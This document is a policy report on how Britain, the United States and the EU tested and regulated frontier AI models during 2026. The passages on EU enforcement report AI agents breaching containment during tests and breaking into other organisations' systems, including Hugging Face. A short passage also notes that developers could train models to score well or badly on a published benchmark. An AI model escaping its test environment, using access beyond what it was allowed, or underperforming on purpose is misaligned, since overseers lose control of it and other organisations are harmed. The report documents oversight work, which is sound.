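On 30 November, after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that he said had been carried out with the help of AI tools, Burnham read MPs part of a letter from the institute's directors. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned that companies were using AI to build their next models. They thought, though with great uncertainty, that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*.

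Burnham responded by creating a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and by calling for an international agreement. One of the proposed agreement's four principles is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. Yet 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* only asks companies to be open and offers them the institute's help with evaluation. The institute is also to publish proposals for international standards.

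Testing in Britain was still voluntary in early December. Burnham hopes to conclude the agreement he calls the Manchester Compact during Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* puts the summit in November 2027, about a year after the committee asked for a bill.

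## 2026: American testing moves towards the national security agencies

Testing also remained voluntary in the United States throughout 2026, but responsibility for it shifted. In May, CAISI was signing up more developers for its evaluations. In June, President Trump assigned the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which American models the government should examine before release. The NSA is an intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks.

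Both steps seem to have been a response to Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. By early May, before Trump signed the order, American media were reporting that the NSA had obtained Mythos and was testing it, according to Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026).

### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its existing ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. Like the earlier agreements, they cover joint research and testing before and after release. Tom's Hardware concluded in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that every major American frontier developer was now taking part, but Meta was not among the five companies.

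According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. UK AISI tests capabilities without the usual restrictions for the same reason.

The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, which matters when the test itself contains secrets, such as when officials want to know whether a model can find a flaw that only the intelligence agencies know about. Experts from other agencies may join the evaluations, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

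By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The announcement also called CAISI the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI.

White House officials soon told CAISI to take the announcement down while they finished the executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. Transformer dates the removal to May and says the Commerce Department gave no explanation. Neither account suggests that the agreements themselves ended.

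### What CAISI had published

The public has seen only a small part of those 40 or more evaluations, including the two joint tests with the British institute in 2024. CAISI's best-known recent assessments are of Chinese models with published weights, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that CAISI has revealed little about how it evaluates models.

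Chinese models feature so heavily for a practical reason. CAISI can test them without the developer's help and owes the developer no confidentiality, and assessing adversaries' systems is one of its six functions. But these are also the easiest models for outsiders to check, as UK AISI did with the same two. CAISI may be one of very few bodies outside the company to have tested an unreleased American model, so more is lost when that result isn't published.

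The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the early agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing. A company can mention test findings in its own documentation, but Transformer found that the documents for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses discovered by UK AISI and none discovered by CAISI.

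That comparison doesn't prove that CAISI found nothing. Some of its findings may be classified, or the companies may have left them out. Transformer also reports that people in Washington rate CAISI's staff highly. The staff include Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who previously led work at OpenAI on making models behave as their developers intend.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Its review process covers one kind of danger, a model's ability to carry out or assist cyberattacks, and has four steps:

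1. The NSA leads the development of a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities. It works with the national cyber director, who advises the President on cybersecurity, as well as the President's science adviser, the Defense Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks.
2. The director of the NSA decides whether a model reaches the classified threshold. If it does, it becomes a "covered frontier model".
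3. The government asks the developer for access to the model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, before making it more widely available.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the wait between the first government test and the public release could be much longer than a month. If a developer gives the government a covered model on 1 March, by 31 March it can let partners such as a bank or an electricity company use the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems. The public release might follow weeks later, once they have fixed what they found.

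The order doesn't define a covered frontier model. It gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to work out the benchmark and the procedure for access. A company can't compare its model with a classified threshold it isn't allowed to see. Unless some of its staff have security clearances, it probably has to ask the NSA whether its model is covered.

A developer may refuse to take part. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review could miss dangerous models if major developers decline, if officials define "covered" too narrowly or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It also points out that federal systems holding sensitive details of many models would be an attractive target for spies. The order provides no new money for this work.

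Events in the same month gave companies a reason to cooperate anyway. The government used export controls to force Anthropic to shut down its most advanced models for nineteen days, and OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 to a limited group for two weeks before its general release. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) thinks developers have probably calculated that resisting the government would hurt them more than complying. If she is right, the review is less voluntary in practice than in law. The threat comes from export controls, so CAISI and the NSA can benefit from it without needing any power of their own.

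### What the order left for CAISI

CAISI does not appear in the Congressional Research Service's list of agencies' duties under the order. Its parent agency, NIST, appears once, as one of several agencies helping the Treasury with a voluntary framework for companies to disclose their models. NIST is not listed as having a role in the benchmark, although it specialises in measurement.

Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on the national security agencies' use of AI. It instructed the Secretaries of Defense and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA to work with industry to protect data centres and advanced AI, including through joint testing. According to the Wall Street Journal, the memorandum's section on AI threats mentions security officials but not CAISI.

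CAISI was also absent from Gold Eagle, a July 2026 White House initiative to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across agencies, although the Commerce Department took part. Gold Eagle's work resembles that of the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse that the order directed the Treasury to set up.

Some officials were annoyed because they thought the order had given a new group the work that CAISI was already doing. The order was a victory for Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wanted security to count for more in evaluations. OpenAI instead asked for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities, and its executive Chris Lehane said the centre was capable of sophisticated testing. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI czar, worried that an overzealous process would slow companies down whoever ran it.

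Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, reportedly still received a briefing on the capabilities of the Anthropic model that the government was about to block, and his staff seem to have tested it days earlier. Transformer found little sign that the tests affected the decision, which it attributes to a struggle for influence among Bessent, Sacks, the White House chief of staff and others. The article also cites a report that CAISI would play a "crucial" role in the new voluntary standards, but does not explain what that role would be.

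In practice CAISI still covers the subjects the order leaves out, including chemical and biological risks, Chinese models and unclassified guidance. It could also supply the NSA with tests, but whether it does is not public.

### The unpublished framework of August

On 3 August the White House said the voluntary framework for evaluating models was finished. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials had met the 1 August deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen them. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that they also withheld the metrics and when companies would start using the framework.

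Officials and journalists disclosed a few details. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tests assess a model's offensive cyber capabilities and that talks about the next steps were under way in early August. The White House had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic. Semafor's *View* cites a Politico report that the review would apply only to the most advanced models from American developers and exempt cheaper ones.

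If the Politico report is correct, the framework doesn't cover Chinese models. The government could hardly expect Z.ai to submit a model voluntarily, and once the weights are public, reviewers can only warn people about the model.

The framework's secrecy soon led to a lawsuit against federal agencies. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported on 3 September that the suit came amid allegations that the administration might be using the framework to hide corruption and the manipulation of AI. The group Protect Democracy criticised how little the agencies had revealed. Outsiders cannot test the allegation while the document is secret, which is a problem for the administration too if the allegation is false. A week later, CBS News found that the White House had still not released the framework.

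### Who halted publication, and how far

The Wall Street Journal first reported the halt the week after Trump signed the order, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said administration officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government implemented the order, but that it could continue testing models and working with other agencies. Asked about this, a White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, but praised Cairncross and said the whole administration was working closely together.

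Transformer also places the halt in June, though some later accounts give the impression that it came in August. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) mentions August, but as the month when Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, so the accounts agree on the date of the halt.

The reports agree less on how much stopped. CAISI still published some work, so the Associated Press's statement in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, after the reported instruction, and NIST later announced that CAISI had completed an assessment of it. A late July NDTV article on Fall's resignation already describes that assessment as published. CAISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI came out in July, and its draft guidance on measuring how much a model helps its user followed in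 November.

Two explanations fit this record. The halt may have applied only to American models, whose developers share them in confidence and compete with one another. Or officials may have ordered a general halt, then made exceptions for reports that suited them, such as those about Chinese competitors. Either way, reports that cover only Chinese models can mislead readers about where the risks are.

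Officials had linked the halt to carrying out the order. They finished the framework in August, but nobody has announced that CAISI may publish freely again.

### DualChem

In the autumn of 2026, Scale AI, which builds testing infrastructure for companies and governments, published DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions. It is the first benchmark from a research agreement that Scale and CAISI announced in February 2025. The government chose the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, and Scale's research lead for the project worked alongside CAISI.

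DualChem contains realistic, ambiguous questions about molecular design, synthesis procedures and the handling of information, any of which an honest chemist might ask. Experts compiled them, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Earlier benchmarks mostly contained openly harmful requests, such as a request for a poison recipe.

Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. The researchers were more surprised by which questions the models refused. They had expected the models to refuse questions with high risk and little benefit, and to answer those with low risk and high benefit, but found no such pattern. The models' assessments of how dangerous a question was often differed from those of experts, and even when a model identified a possible dual use, it usually answered.

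This is useful evidence that safeguards handle ambiguous chemistry badly, but weaker evidence of how much a model would help a would-be poisoner. Someone who gets two correct answers out of three may not be able to tell which one is wrong, and must still obtain the materials and do the laboratory work. Refusing every ambiguous question would not be a good solution, since most people who ask them are presumably chemists or students.

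Scale also has a commercial interest in the project. Its head of policy, Max Fenkell, said the company could build similar tests "over and over again" in whatever fields the government cares about. That interest doesn't make the results wrong, but a civilian agency with more staff could do more of this work itself.

DualChem is also an example of partial publication. Scale keeps the test data private because models do better on tests they have seen during training, but it has published the number of questions, the subjects and the overall results.

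### Directors and money

CAISI had three leaders between April and July 2026. Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, led it for four days in April before the White House asked him to resign. Officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Burns had given up his Anthropic shares to take the job.

About a week later he was replaced by Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and had worked at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that serves the government. Fall left in July after three months. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reported that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would take over as acting director. The administration gave no reason for the resignation, but an official told reporters that everyone had understood from the start that Fall's appointment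 was temporary (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

NIST (2026) had announced Raman's confirmation as its director only two weeks earlier, on 6 July. He had been dean of engineering at Purdue University. He was reportedly already looking at candidates to lead CAISI, but in early November the centre still had no permanent director, and Raman was doing both jobs.

Removing Burns probably did more damage than leaving the post vacant would have. People who have worked at a frontier developer know the most about testing frontier models, and few will move across the country for a post they might lose because of their previous employer. There is a real concern that a centre full of former employees would be too friendly to the companies it tests, but the White House was objecting to one particular company.

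CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, brings the total for the year to about $15 million. The loan seems to explain why Transformer puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while the Associated Press puts it at eight times.

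Few politicians defend CAISI's current funding. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", because experts in testing can easily earn more in the private sector. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the bill to establish the centre in law, thinks it will eventually need closer to $100 million a year. He proposed that amount in committee but withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know the exact figure. A House rule would also have been an obstacle, because it bars such a bill from exceeding the $20 million ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee.

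### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

By autumn the White House was making most decisions about frontier AI. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the set of safety commitments discussed by Arnold & Porter. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called it "tremendous self-policing". The accord is voluntary, and by early November the administration had not explained how it would check compliance.

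Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights organisation that works on technology, asked what role is left for government testers if companies set up their own evaluation systems and hire outside firms. One answer is that a company would find it more embarrassing to drop a government agency than to change auditors. CAISI's agreements with companies are voluntary, so a company could still limit what CAISI sees or end the agreement, as it could with a hired evaluator.

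On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, heads the Force, which coordinates federal work on AI. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* also names Emil Michael of the Pentagon, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the federal personnel office as members. It mentions nobody from NIST, though its list may be incomplete. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, reports that CISA was missing from the Force.

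Other departments adapted quickly. The Justice Department set up a task force to coordinate its cases involving AI and act as its main contact with the Force, as Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains. The Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November but did not change its programmes, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

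CAISI also moved closer to the White House. A CNA headline in October said CAISI officials were to move there. In November, the Associated Press described a looser arrangement, in which CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials, who asked not to be named because they feared consequences for current staff. CAISI formally remains part of NIST.

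Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money, and both could happen. CAISI had little influence over the decisions on Mythos and Fable when it reported only through the Commerce Department, so a direct line to the White House might give its tests more influence. But an informal line leaves no public record of what the White House asked for, and since the removal of Burns, staff know that White House officials can force someone out of the centre within days.

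Cairncross, the official most closely associated with the publication halt, has since left. Isenstadt and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on 19 November that he was stepping down and wanted to give Trump time to have a successor confirmed before Democrats took over the Senate in January. But the Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, another Wall Street Journal report, states that Trump supported firing him because he lacked the credentials for the job. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, became acting director, according to Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*.

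Davies has spent much of her career in corporate cybersecurity, and her appointment is another sign that the White House treats frontier models mainly as a cybersecurity problem. Her arrival has not led to any announced change in CAISI's instructions. Pressure for change is more likely to come from the new Congress, where Democrats have already complained that the administration defers too much to technology companies.

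### Secret tests or published ones

One argument for testing by the NSA is that its staff attack and defend computer systems for a living and know of classified weaknesses. A civilian tester without that knowledge could mistake a serious capability for a harmless one. There are also good reasons to keep the tests secret. A published benchmark would show foreign governments which kinds of attack worry American officials most, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it.

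Semafor's columnist argues instead that there is not much to hide. He thinks nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, and that the framework's real purpose is to give the government a head start in understanding what new models can do. He compares AI to the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which became safe only after decades of regulation and research.

The comparison also supports the other side, because aviation became safer partly through investigators publishing the causes of crashes and other engineers learning from them. If the science of testing models is as immature as he says, the NSA will make mistakes, and outsiders are less likely to find them without seeing the methods or results.

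The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects more specifically that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, and that no outside technical expert can catch an error. The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and they don't take money from developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

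This would solve the problem of secrecy better than the problem of independence. The research centres already work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would have some reason not to annoy the NSA, though little reason to favour OpenAI. They could still catch technical mistakes, which is the federation's main concern.

De Mooy accepts that the government should review frontier models before release and keep some of its methods classified, but she wants it to publish the threshold, the time limits and the outcomes. Export controls have worked roughly like this for decades, with public limits on encryption key length or chip performance, while the government's methods of assessment stayed secret.

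Her analogy is imperfect, because hacking ability is harder to measure than the length of an encryption key. She suggests a public screen based on computing power or capabilities, so that developers would know whether to expect a review. The classified tests would come afterwards. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations already works this way. It is crude, but every developer can calculate whether a model exceeds it.

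Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research organisation, argues that treating AI as a national security issue pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. A hacking benchmark would also miss an agent that deceives its user or a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. The NSA is the wrong agency to look for such failures, and CAISI's mandate barely covers them.

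Security is a strong reason to withhold the test questions and any newly discovered flaws, but a much weaker reason to withhold the rest of what the White House has kept secret. An attacker would learn almost nothing from the date the reviews began, the number of models the NSA has examined, or the criteria for trusted partners. Those criteria determine which companies get months or weeks to repair their systems before everyone else. The federation wants NIST to write and publish them, in consultation with the NSA and CISA. In October, four months after Trump signed the order, no criteria were yet available to companies.

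## August 2026 onwards: the EU begins enforcement

In the summer of 2026, American developers could still decline US government tests. In the EU, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August, a year after they began to apply.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* plays down the start of enforcement, saying that "in one important way, nothing changes in August" and calling informal talks with companies "a first tool of choice".

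The Act did bring other changes for the public that day. Chatbots must now tell people that they are not talking to a human, and deepfakes must be labelled, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Authorities also began enforcing the Act's bans on the most harmful uses of AI, such as systems that manipulate people.

The AI Office opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for firms that build on another company's model. If OpenAI failed to give the software firm in the hospital example the information it needs, the firm could report OpenAI through the third channel. The complaint could give the office grounds to open an inquiry, though it would not prove a breach.

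### How a case proceeds

In the earlier example, a company with a turnover of €20 billion may have underestimated how much its new model helps amateurs break into networks. If its engineers can explain their test results in the technical compliance dialogue, the matter probably ends there.

Otherwise the office sends a request for information. Each request must give its legal basis, purpose and deadline and warn of possible fines, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for not replying, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

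If the answers are insufficient, the Commission may hold another, more structured dialogue about the company's own tests, and it can then evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, describes the access the Commission can demand. This may include the model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it, and can extend to everything the company's own employees can access. The Commission can also require the company to switch off logs of what the testers do, because a company that could read the test questions might train its next model on them.

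Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The company can object to the choice. Such a contract does not automatically exclude the expert. This is probably sensible, because few people outside the developers know how to test a frontier model, and developers hire many of them.

If the evaluation confirms the suspicion, the Commission can require the company to add safeguards and, in the worst case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The company can avoid this by offering commitments, such as blocking certain requests for hacking tools. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where a company can settle a case by promising to change its behaviour. The Commission can make the promise legally binding and take no further action.

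In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It can do this if the model threatens serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the provider appears at first sight to have broken the Act.

CCIA Europe (2026), an industry lobby group, objected to that power while it was still in draft. It argued that the AI Act allows interim measures only against AI systems, and that a regulation implementing the Act cannot extend them to models. It also objected that an order against a model could disrupt many products that other companies have built on it, and that providers would have no right to be heard first. The Commission kept the power, and the article that grants it still does not mention a hearing. The first company to receive such an order would therefore have an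 argument to make in court, although the Act already lets the Commission have a model withdrawn by the slower route.

### The fine and the right of reply

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company in the example, 3% is €600 million.

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the fixed sum is the limit, so a start-up with €100 million in turnover could in theory be fined 15% of its turnover. The Commission must keep the fine proportionate to the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, which makes a fine that large unlikely.

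The same maximum applies to a company that withholds information, gives false or incomplete answers, or denies access to its model. The Commission has to show only that the company acted intentionally or negligently, not that the model is dangerous. Article 101 sets no lower maximum for refusals. Christoph gives one of 1% of turnover, but that figure appears in the Act's separate rules on AI systems, as the maximum for misleading a national authority.

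Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The company receives every document that the findings mention, with other firms' secrets blacked out. A few outside lawyers and technical experts hired by the company can normally see the full file, but they may not show the secret parts to the company.

The company can then appeal to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. An appeal carries some risk, but a company fined €600 million would almost certainly try it.

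### The first requests, August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's date of 29 August cannot be right, because Euractiv reported the requests on 26 August.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which may be a legal term as well as a description. Under the Act's rules for AI systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request, but it can be fined for a false answer. It must answer a request made by formal decision. Article 101, which covers models, does not make this distinction, so few lawyers would advise a developer to ignore a simple request.

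One set of questions concerned safety. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv what the office wanted to know:

- how developers protect their models, and the buildings that house them, so that neither people nor an AI system can steal a model;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with the evaluators' advice;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

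The Commission included guidance on how an outside evaluation should work.

The other set of questions, about copyright, went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered the office's informal questions.

Virkkunen did not name the recipients in August. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that she later said about ten companies had been contacted about safety and about 20 about copyright, and confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms were among them. Euractiv and Mondaq report that more than 30 companies were contacted about copyright alone. They may have mistaken the total for the copyright figure, since cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* gives more than 30 for both subjects together.

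Not every developer received a request, because the office had already been in close contact with some of them. The Commission had said that companies outside the Code could expect more questions than its signatories, but outsiders cannot check whether it did this without a full list of recipients. OpenAI and Anthropic received requests even though both had signed the Code.

### More questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

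By October the office was concentrating on the summer's incidents, in which AI agents had entered other organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin's (2026) *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

On Friday 6 November the office sent both companies further questions, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She said the companies had answered the earlier requests and reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

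The European Commission gave its own account on 25 November in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It said it had asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and their safety and security practices.

The Commission appears to have gone no further by early December. In Lisbon, Virkkunen spoke of investigations as something the Commission could still open, although news reports had called what it had done so far an investigation. It had not announced a compulsory evaluation, an order to change a model or a fine.

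### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during a test?

The companies may have a legal defence. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Some lawyers think the Act's exemption for research means the office has no power over testing. On their reading, the break-in at Hugging Face might have happened too early in a model's development for the Act to apply.

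The Commission has a decent answer, because Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks that could come from a model's development as well as its use, and the Commission thinks a model's life begins with its main training run. OpenAI and Anthropic also reported incidents to the office, which suggests they did not want to rely on the exemption.

The November questions partly avoid the problem, because when the office asks what a company has changed in its security practices, the answer also concerns models already on sale, to which the duties clearly apply. But if the Commission tried to fine a company for the escape itself, the Court of Justice would probably have to decide how far the exemption reaches.

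### National authorities and the AI Omnibus

The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025, made the AI Office responsible for supervising more of the systems that companies build with general-purpose models.

The office now has exclusive authority over systems like ChatGPT, whose maker also builds the underlying model, including when another company in the same group makes the model. It also supervises AI systems built into the very large platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services. National authorities supervise the remaining systems, except those that EU institutions use, which the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees.

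The Omnibus spares a company like OpenAI from dealing with up to 27 national authorities over ChatGPT, and the amended Act lets the AI Office inspect premises and interview people in such cases. But the Commission has also designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, so its Digital Services Act (DSA) team supervises ChatGPT too. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Lena-Maria Böswald of interface, a policy research group, wants the DSA team and the AI Office to connect their risk assessments.

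The better-known part of the Omnibus delays the main rules for high-risk systems, which were due in August 2026. The Act classes a system as high-risk if it could seriously affect people's safety or rights, as software that sorts job applications might. Wilson Sonsini and the Commission give the new timetable, which leaves the dates for general-purpose models unchanged.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
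| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement for general-purpose models, and most transparency rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marks on the output of generative systems already on the market in August |
| 2 August 2027 | Compliance for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
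| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems such as recruitment software |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products |

For more than a year, a recruiter's software may run on a model that the AI Office supervises closely, while the high-risk rules for the software itself do not yet apply. Enforcing those rules will depend on 27 governments. The Commission has already reminded the governments to designate their authorities and give those authorities enough resources.

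### The Act's own panel of experts

The AI Act has its own scientific panel of 60 members, compared with 40 on the UN Panel. The Commission appointed the members in June 2026 for renewable two-year terms, with no more than three from any country. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN Panel, is a member. The EU panel helps officials supervise particular companies, which the UN Panel does not do.

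The panel's strongest power is to issue a formal alert warning the AI Office that a model poses a systemic risk. After an alert, the office can evaluate the model without first finding the company's answers insufficient. The experts also advise on which models have systemic risk and how to test those models. The Commission can appoint the experts directly as evaluators, and national authorities can ask them for help.

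At a special meeting on 9 October, the panel discussed the loss-of-control incidents with Virkkunen. It then contributed questions to the requests for OpenAI and Anthropic. The members met in person for the first time on 23 November and began planning work on evaluations and on several risks, including cyberattacks and manipulation.

Most members work at universities, and the rest work in independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector. The European Commission publishes their declarations of interest so outsiders can look for conflicts, which matters when a member might examine a company's unreleased model. The UN does not have to publish declarations for its own panel. The EU panel's members sit in a personal capacity and most have other jobs, so they cannot replace a permanent staff.

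### Forty people in the safety unit

The AI Office has more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Virkkunen gave the European Parliament these numbers and said that most people in the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

If the unit divided its staff evenly among the ten or so companies that received safety questions, each company would get about four people. They would have to read its risk assessments, check its tests, follow up its incidents and keep pace with its new models. UK AISI, which has no law to enforce, has more than twice as many technical staff. The unit is about a quarter of the size that Pour Demain recommends for 2030.

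The comparison is slightly unfair to the office, because it can hire outside experts and has help from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on verifying and controlling AI systems, as its lead scientific adviser. Under the Act, companies do most of the testing themselves, so the office needs enough skill to recognise a bad test, which takes fewer people than repeating every test.

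Recognising a bad test still takes experience of running good ones, and the office is behind in gaining that experience. Less than a month before enforcement began, Executive Vice-President Virkkunen announced a call to expand the EU's capacity for evaluating AI, which should be operational by 2027 (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). She also promised a secure platform by the end of 2026, but it is mainly for testing how hospitals, banks and others could use AI models in their own cyber defence. If the office had to evaluate a frontier model this winter, it would probably rely heavily on outsiders.

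*New York Times* journalists interviewed more than 20 people and concluded that staffing and budget limits had hampered enforcement of the Act, according to Uuk's summary of their findings. The Omnibus has meanwhile given the AI Office more products to supervise.

### Pressure from Washington

Any fine would be the Commission's decision, and the commissioners also have to think about trade, defence and Europe's dependence on American technology.

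After the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A €600 million fine on an American developer could therefore lead to tariffs that cost European exporters far more than the fine itself.

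The Google case also shows that the Commission will sometimes accept the risk. In January 2026 it had opened a formal investigation into Elon Musk's platform X over sexual images made with its Grok tool, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. In both cases it relied on laws it had enforced for longer than the AI Act, with more experienced staff. It has not yet shown the same willingness under the AI Act, where the facts are more technical and the harm may not have happened.

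Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, is an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and belongs to her party. He said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods were too slow for AI. The enforcement powers had been in force for about two months at that point, but the incidents he had in mind had taken only days.

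### Has the threat of fines changed anything?

The office's defenders reply that fines are the wrong measure of success, because a regulator that can impose a large penalty often does not need to if companies change their behaviour during talks. The Commission says its dialogues since 2025 have aimed to improve how companies assess and reduce risks. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative and expects it to demand more preparation now.

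Christoph offers the DSA as a precedent. The Commission opened cases against large platforms within months of the law taking effect. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but he thinks they made companies take the rules more seriously. On that view, it is normal for enforcement to begin with a few months of questions to OpenAI and Anthropic.

The EU's upcoming compulsory powers may have helped it get access to Anthropic's Mythos model. The EU had been asking for months when the company agreed in June, about two months before those powers were due to begin. But Anthropic had also been offering the model to other organisations for defensive work, so it might have agreed anyway.

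The copyright requests are a better test. Those companies had ignored either the duty to publish a training summary or the office's informal questions while the Commission could not punish them. If most of them now publish proper summaries, the power to fine will have worked where informal talks did not. Anyone can check this, because the summaries must be public.

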